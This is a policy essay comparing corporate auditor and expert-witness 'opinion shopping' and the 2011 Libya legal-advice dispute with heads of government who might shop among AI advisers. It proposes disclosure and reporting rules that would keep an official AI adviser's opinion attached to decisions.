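If companies shop for opinions, those whose chances of a favourable opinion would improve more with a new auditor should dismiss their auditors more often. In the UK they did, and the effect was highly statistically significant. UK companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditors, so disclosure rules may have prevented the same behaviour in the United States.

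*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) used a model to predict which opinions companies would receive from their old and new auditors, drawing on more than 19,000 US audit opinions from 1996 to 1998. Lennox attributed 142 of 828 auditor dismissals, or 17%, to opinion shopping. In these cases, switching cut the predicted chance of a modified opinion by 18 percentage points on average. In the other dismissals, it raised the chance by 1.7 points, which helps to explain why studies that grouped all dismissals together found no improvement. The 17% may include companies that switched for other reasons, because Lennox counted a dismissal as opinion shopping whenever the model predicted a better opinion from the new auditor.

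The dismissals attributed to shopping also came later in the financial year, on average 49 days before it ended, compared with 105 days for the other dismissals. Managers may have waited until they were sure of bad news, spent longer looking for a compliant auditor, or wanted to leave the new auditor less time to find problems.

Where a company had an audit committee, the committee approved 38% of opinion-shopping dismissals and 65% of other auditor dismissals. A committee that did not approve a dismissal may have objected or taken no part, but Lennox used the number of committee meetings to separate the two possibilities and concluded that the committees were objecting. Independent members were then more likely to leave committees that had objected. The data don't show whether they resigned in protest or managers pushed them out, but either leaves the committee weaker the next time.

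These companies were operating before Sarbanes-Oxley, but the Act does not seem to have ended opinion shopping. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* reports on research covering more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012, which found that companies could still shop successfully for audit opinions and that doing so was associated with lower audit quality. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) notes that a company can also shop by keeping an agreeable auditor, which a rule triggered by a change of auditor would miss. Similarly, a leader may keep one AI adviser for years because it rarely objects.

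Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies could get a more agreeable opinion by changing audit firms, but not by changing the partner in charge at the same firm. An earlier study had found that changing partners did work in China. For AI, changing partners would be roughly like asking another model from the same developer, so a rule on changes of adviser should cover new versions as well as new suppliers.

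A client who gets a better opinion after switching may still have acted in good faith. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that moved to another office of the same audit firm. The auditors' opinions on whether these companies could survive improved, and the researchers thought this was mainly because larger, more specialised offices had better information. A head of government might likewise have a good reason to prefer an adviser that knows more about the region.

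*Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* examines the use of pay consultants at large UK companies from 2002 to 2008. Executives received larger rises and less risky pay packages in the year their company replaced its main consultant. Companies that added consultants did not give larger rises than those that didn't, possibly because the original consultant was still there to object.

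### Credit ratings and complex questions

Shopping for opinions can mislead investors even when every adviser is honest. In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp tried to explain why credit ratings had become inflated shortly before the financial crisis, although issuers of bonds and other securities had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s. In their model, each agency gives an unbiased estimate of an asset's value, but the issuer can look at several ratings and publish the most favourable.

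Rating agencies nearly agree about simple assets, so an issuer gains little by shopping for the best rating. As assets become more complex, the agencies' ratings differ more, and the highest one overstates the asset's quality by more on average. Suppose the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one rating grade. The higher of two ratings will then overstate the asset's quality by 0.56 of a grade on average, and the highest of five by 1.16 grades. Growing complexity can therefore inflate published ratings even if no agency becomes less honest.

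More competition among agencies makes the problem worse in this model, because the issuer has more ratings to choose from. Having investors commission the ratings reduces the bias, but it may also destroy the market for ratings, since nobody wants to pay for information that others can use for free.

Honest advisers can easily disagree about whether an enemy will retaliate against a military strike, just as honest raters can disagree more easily about a complicated security than about a simple bond. The decisions with the highest stakes may therefore be the ones on which it is easiest to shop for an agreeable opinion. A growing supply of good AI models makes this easier still.

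### Libya, 2011

In 2011 President Obama received legal advice against continuing the air campaign in Libya, but followed other lawyers who said he could continue it. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 bars US forces from remaining in "hostilities" for more than sixty days without authorisation from Congress. The campaign reached that limit on 20 May. The administration argued that US involvement had no longer amounted to hostilities after NATO took command in early April. Since then, American warplanes had struck Libyan air defences about 60 times, and drones had fired missiles about 30 times.

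The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), part of the Justice Department, normally settles such questions for the executive branch. Its acting head, Caroline Krass, and the Pentagon's top lawyer, Jeh Johnson, both concluded that the campaign did amount to hostilities (Goldsmith, 2011, *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh*). Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, disagreed, and Obama took Koh's side.

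Morrison (2011), in *Libya, “Hostilities,” the Office of Legal Counsel*, objects mainly to the procedure the White House followed. Normally the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) collects the views of the agencies concerned and gives its own best reading of the law. That reading binds the executive branch unless the Attorney General or the president overrules it, which they almost never do. According to press reports, the White House instead told agencies to send their views straight to its own counsel, Bob Bauer, who passed them to the president, so OLC's opinion was only one of several. Morrison, a law professor who had served in government, warns that these reports probably came from officials with agendas and may be incomplete.

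Morrison argues that OLC's answer should count for more than another lawyer's because lawyers elsewhere in government may properly look for the best respectable defence of what their client wants to do, and such a defence exists for many policies. Suppose legality is a yes-or-no fact, and such a lawyer can defend 95% of lawful operations and 75% of unlawful ones. If OLC is as accurate as the 80% adviser and objects, the odds that an operation is lawful fall from even to 1 to 4. The other lawyer's approval then raises them only to about 1 to 3. Koh may, however, have been giving his own best reading, which he defended at length before the Senate.

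Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors whom Morrison criticises, think instead that OLC's job is to supply a legal justification for the president's important policies, and that when it won't, he should treat it as "just another adviser". Morrison answers with an episode from George W. Bush's presidency, when senior Justice Department officials, including OLC's head, Goldsmith, refused to certify a secret surveillance programme. The White House threatened to go ahead anyway, and backed down only after almost all the department's leaders had prepared to resign. An AI adviser can't resign, though its custodian's staff could.

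Morrison also argues that presidents benefit from an office that can refuse them. Congress, the press and the courts give weight to OLC's approval because they believe it might have objected. If presidents often overruled it, the office would start tilting its opinions in their favour to stay relevant, and its approval would lose that value. The Libya campaign comes close to an example, because the administration relied heavily on OLC's opinion that the president could begin the operation without Congress, then set its advice aside when it objected to continuing. Outsiders could reasonably ask whether the first opinion would have mattered if it had been unfavourable.

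Public criticism was the main penalty, as it is for a company that reports a disagreement with its auditor. But an SEC rule requires the company to report the disagreement, whereas the public learned of OLC's objection through a leak. Morrison explicitly assumes that the president's decision becomes public, so the prospect of criticism offers less protection when the operation itself is secret.

A new custodian would lack the decades of tradition that protect OLC. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed replacing the office with a tribunal of nine judges serving staggered twelve-year terms. Morrison replies that if the president could still overrule the tribunal, it would have no more authority than OLC and less tradition behind it. A post on Lawfare, a national security law site, predicted that the tribunal would combine the rigidity of courts with the strategic behaviour of agencies.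 A custodian would have to earn credibility through its record, including times when the leader took its adviser's objection seriously.

### When a leader gains from an adviser that might object

Morrison's argument about credibility holds better for some leaders than others. Suppose a legislature starts out 50% confident that a planned strike is good and will support it only if that confidence reaches 70%. Without a credible adviser, the head of government never gets the legislature's support. She gains a great deal from an adviser that publishes every opinion and is right 80% of the time, because it approves half her plans and each approval raises the legislature's confidence to 80%.

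Now suppose the legislature needs only 40% confidence to support a plan. It supports every plan when there is no adviser, but each objection from the adviser lowers its confidence to 20%, so the leader loses its support half the time. A leader with a loyal majority therefore has little reason to want a credible adviser, and other institutions are also least likely to restrain such a leader.

Better information should appeal to more leaders, since even one who doesn't need to persuade anyone wants her plans to succeed. Suppose that half the strikes a leader plans would be good, and that a good strike gains her one unit, a bad one loses her one, and doing nothing gains her zero. Following an adviser that is right 80% of the time would then gain her an average of 0.3 units per plan, and 90% accuracy would raise that to 0.4. But a private model with 80% accuracy would also gain her 0.3, and nobody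 else would hear its objections. To be more useful to her, the custodian's adviser needs information that the private one lacks, for example because intelligence agencies send their assessments to it directly.

### Why a ban on other systems would be hard to enforce

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. At four bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good laptop. The head of government's aides could run it with the network switched off, give it any system prompt they liked and delete the conversation afterwards, and no supplier would have a record. To enforce a ban on this, inspectors would have to search the personal devices of the leader, her staff and probably their friends.

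Some open-weight models are less capable than the best commercial ones, but this hardly matters to someone who only wants a persuasive page in favour of a strike. An outright ban on consulting other models would also forbid honest second opinions, which improve decisions when the principal hears them all. It would do nothing about human advisers, who can be just as agreeable.

A more realistic aim is to stop a private answer from replacing the official one. Outsiders have no reason to trust an approval from a model whose instructions the aides wrote. The custodian's adviser can offer an attested record, which a model on a laptop in the leader's office cannot. Four rules could make use of that difference, each with an existing counterpart for auditors, lawyers or expert witnesses.

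### Attaching the adviser's opinion to the decision

A law could require the attested opinion to accompany every decision of a certain kind, such as an order to use force. Public companies already work under such a rule. If a company's auditor is not registered with the audit regulator, the SEC treats the company's accounts as unaudited and the filing as deficient.

A rule for leaders should not copy the SEC's refusal to accept an adverse opinion, in which the auditor concludes that the accounts are not fairly presented. Because a company needs an opinion that is acceptable as well as genuine, its managers have a strong reason to shop for a more agreeable auditor. A head of government should be able to order a strike with the adviser's objection attached. The rule would then never stop an operation, and she would have less to gain from obtaining approval by other means.

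If publishing the opinion were voluntary, a refusal to publish would reveal little. Suppose a leader publishes no objections and keeps half of the approvals secret for genuine security reasons. Outsiders who hear nothing should lower their confidence in the plan only from 50% to 40%, whereas seeing an objection would lower it to 20%. A leader can hide an objection among the legitimate secrets, so attaching the opinion has to be compulsory, even if outsiders can't read a sensitive opinion until much later.

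A principal can still avoid the rule by defining the decision differently. The Libya dispute was about whether air strikes were "hostilities", and she could likewise call a new strike part of an operation that the adviser had already reviewed. She could also ask a question too narrow to invite an objection, such as which of two dates is better. Or she could wait until the aircraft were ready to take off, as the companies in Lennox's data changed auditors late in the year. The law could list the decisions the rule covers and set a standard question for each, and the custodian could record when the question arrived. In an emergency, the opinion might have to come after the order.

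The best way to make principals value this rule is to give them better information, provided the opinion arrives while they can still change the plan. Morrison makes the same point about OLC, whose advice on the sixty-day limit would have been most useful from the start of the campaign. An adviser that reads the intelligence as it comes in could warn of a problem weeks before the order. Greater credibility would appeal to a leader who needs the legislature's support, but a leader who already has that support would see only the risk of an attached objection.

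### Giving reasons for departing from the opinion

A principal who overrides an objection could be required to explain why in writing. Morrison similarly recommends that presidents insist on having another agency's view in writing before preferring it to OLC's. Writing a view down tests whether it can withstand criticism.

The history of audit regulation suggests that a general duty to give reasons would reveal little. In 1971 the SEC proposed that companies state why they had changed auditors, but after objections it required them to disclose only disagreements. When it reconsidered in 1978, companies and accountants warned that the answers would be empty phrases such as "need a fresh look" or "high fees", and the SEC dropped the idea again. Only 163 of the 828 companies in Lennox's American data volunteered a reason for dismissing their auditor, and the most common reason was a need for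 lower fees.

AI makes empty reasons even easier to produce, because a language model can write three fluent pages in seconds to defend any decision. A determined principal could attach such a document to every strike. The rule could make this harder by requiring the principal to answer the adviser's specific objection and make a prediction that can be checked later. If the adviser predicts retaliation within a month, the head of government would have to state whether she expects it too and, if not, what information the adviser lacks. She could still cite a secret that no reader can verify, but a committee could compare her predictions with events over several years.

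By itself, this rule discourages a leader from consulting the official adviser, since she has nothing to explain if she never consults it. The rule therefore works only where consultation is compulsory. A better-informed adviser would reduce her burden by raising fewer mistaken objections, and it could revise its opinion after reading her reasons. Overriding a respected adviser does her more damage, but if the adviser withdraws an objection after reading her explanation, that will impress a doubtful legislature more than her explanation alone.

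### Disclosing the other systems consulted

If the aides had to list every other system they asked about the strike, along with its answer, readers could tell whether the system that approved was the only one asked or the only one of five to approve. Unlike the SEC's rule, this requirement would also have to cover the advisers the aides rejected.

English courts have developed a closer model for expert witnesses. *Closing down sale* (Urquhart and Payne, 2011) describes how some claimants would obtain a report from one expert, decide not to use it and present a second expert's report instead. In *Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon* (2011), the Court of Appeal approved requiring claimants to disclose the first report as a condition of permission to use the second. Litigants may still consult any expert they like, but they need the court's permission to rely on an expert's evidence, and the court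 can refuse it if they don't disclose the earlier report.

Butler (2021), in *The 'Price' Of Expert Shopping*, discusses a later case about a 2018 fire that badly damaged a hotel. The defendant wanted to replace an expert who had not produced even a draft report. The only written evidence of the expert's opinion was a solicitor's note of a meeting (Expert Evidence, *Rogerson (t/as Cottesmore Hotel, Golf and Country Club) v Eco Top Heat*). The defendant argued that the note was privileged and might not reflect what the expert thought. People who expect to have to disclose advice have a reason not to write it down.

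A head of government's aides could take the same precaution by running an open-weight model on a laptop, reading its answer aloud in a meeting and wiping the disk. They could also list 300 routine queries and bury the important one among them. The rule should cover only systems whose advice on the decision reached the principal or her senior aides, and require those people to sign a statement that the list is complete. This won't expose a careful liar, but hiding a consultation would then require a false official statement, which any aide present could later report. If the law also treats a president's prompts as official records, as the House Democrats argued after the capture of Maduro, deleting them becomes a separate offence.

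This rule would be much easier to accept if the custodian offered second opinions itself. It could give the same documents to models from several developers and show the principal all their answers. She would get better information than from one adviser, and no one would have to rely on her aides for a complete list of opinions. Reporting every answer would also make an approval more credible. If the models' errors were independent, four approvals out of five would put the odds of a good plan at 64 to 1, but shared errors would lower those odds considerably. Second opinions from the custodian would not stop a principal who wants one particular answer from using the laptop.

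### Sending the opinion to someone else

The custodian could also send a copy of every opinion to a third party, such as a legislative committee or an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The former auditor's letter to the SEC serves the same purpose. From 1989, the accounting profession's rules also required audit firms to write directly to the SEC's chief accountant whenever a public company changed auditors, so regulators no longer depended on the company to report the change. SEC staff reviewed every report and could refer suspicious changes for investigation.

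A copy held by a third party protects an objection from aides who would delete it or leave it out of a briefing. The third party can also tell the head of government about the objection directly, which may matter more than any later inquiry if she has not seen it.

A determined principal can respond by rehearsing. Her aides could test the plan on a private model resembling the official adviser, reword it until that model approves, and only then submit it. The third party would receive a single approval, with no trace of the earlier attempts. Rehearsal works better the more closely the private model resembles the official one, so a custodian makes it easier by building its adviser on a public open-weight model. The custodian might instead choose a model whose weights are not public, though this would make outside inspection somewhat harder. The third party could also ask the official adviser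 its own questions about the plan, in words the aides had not prepared.

The principal can also pressure the recipient, for example by trying to replace a committee's chair or withhold a security clearance. Lennox's independent directors show how exposed people can be after they object. Two recipients appointed by different people would be harder to silence. If the principal can't influence them, she may attack the custodian instead, as the Pentagon did when it replaced and then blacklisted a supplier whose terms it disliked.

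This rule is the most likely of the four to discourage frank questions. A head of government who expects a hostile committee to read her doubts by the evening will share them with a private model or with no one. Giving the committee a sealed copy to open after a fixed delay would keep the record safe while she is still thinking.

With such a delay, the prospect of better information could persuade her to consult the adviser early and candidly. But an approval makes her more credible to the legislature only if its members can read it before they vote. She could be allowed to release an opinion early, as long as she released the whole consultation with it, including all her questions and the adviser's answers.
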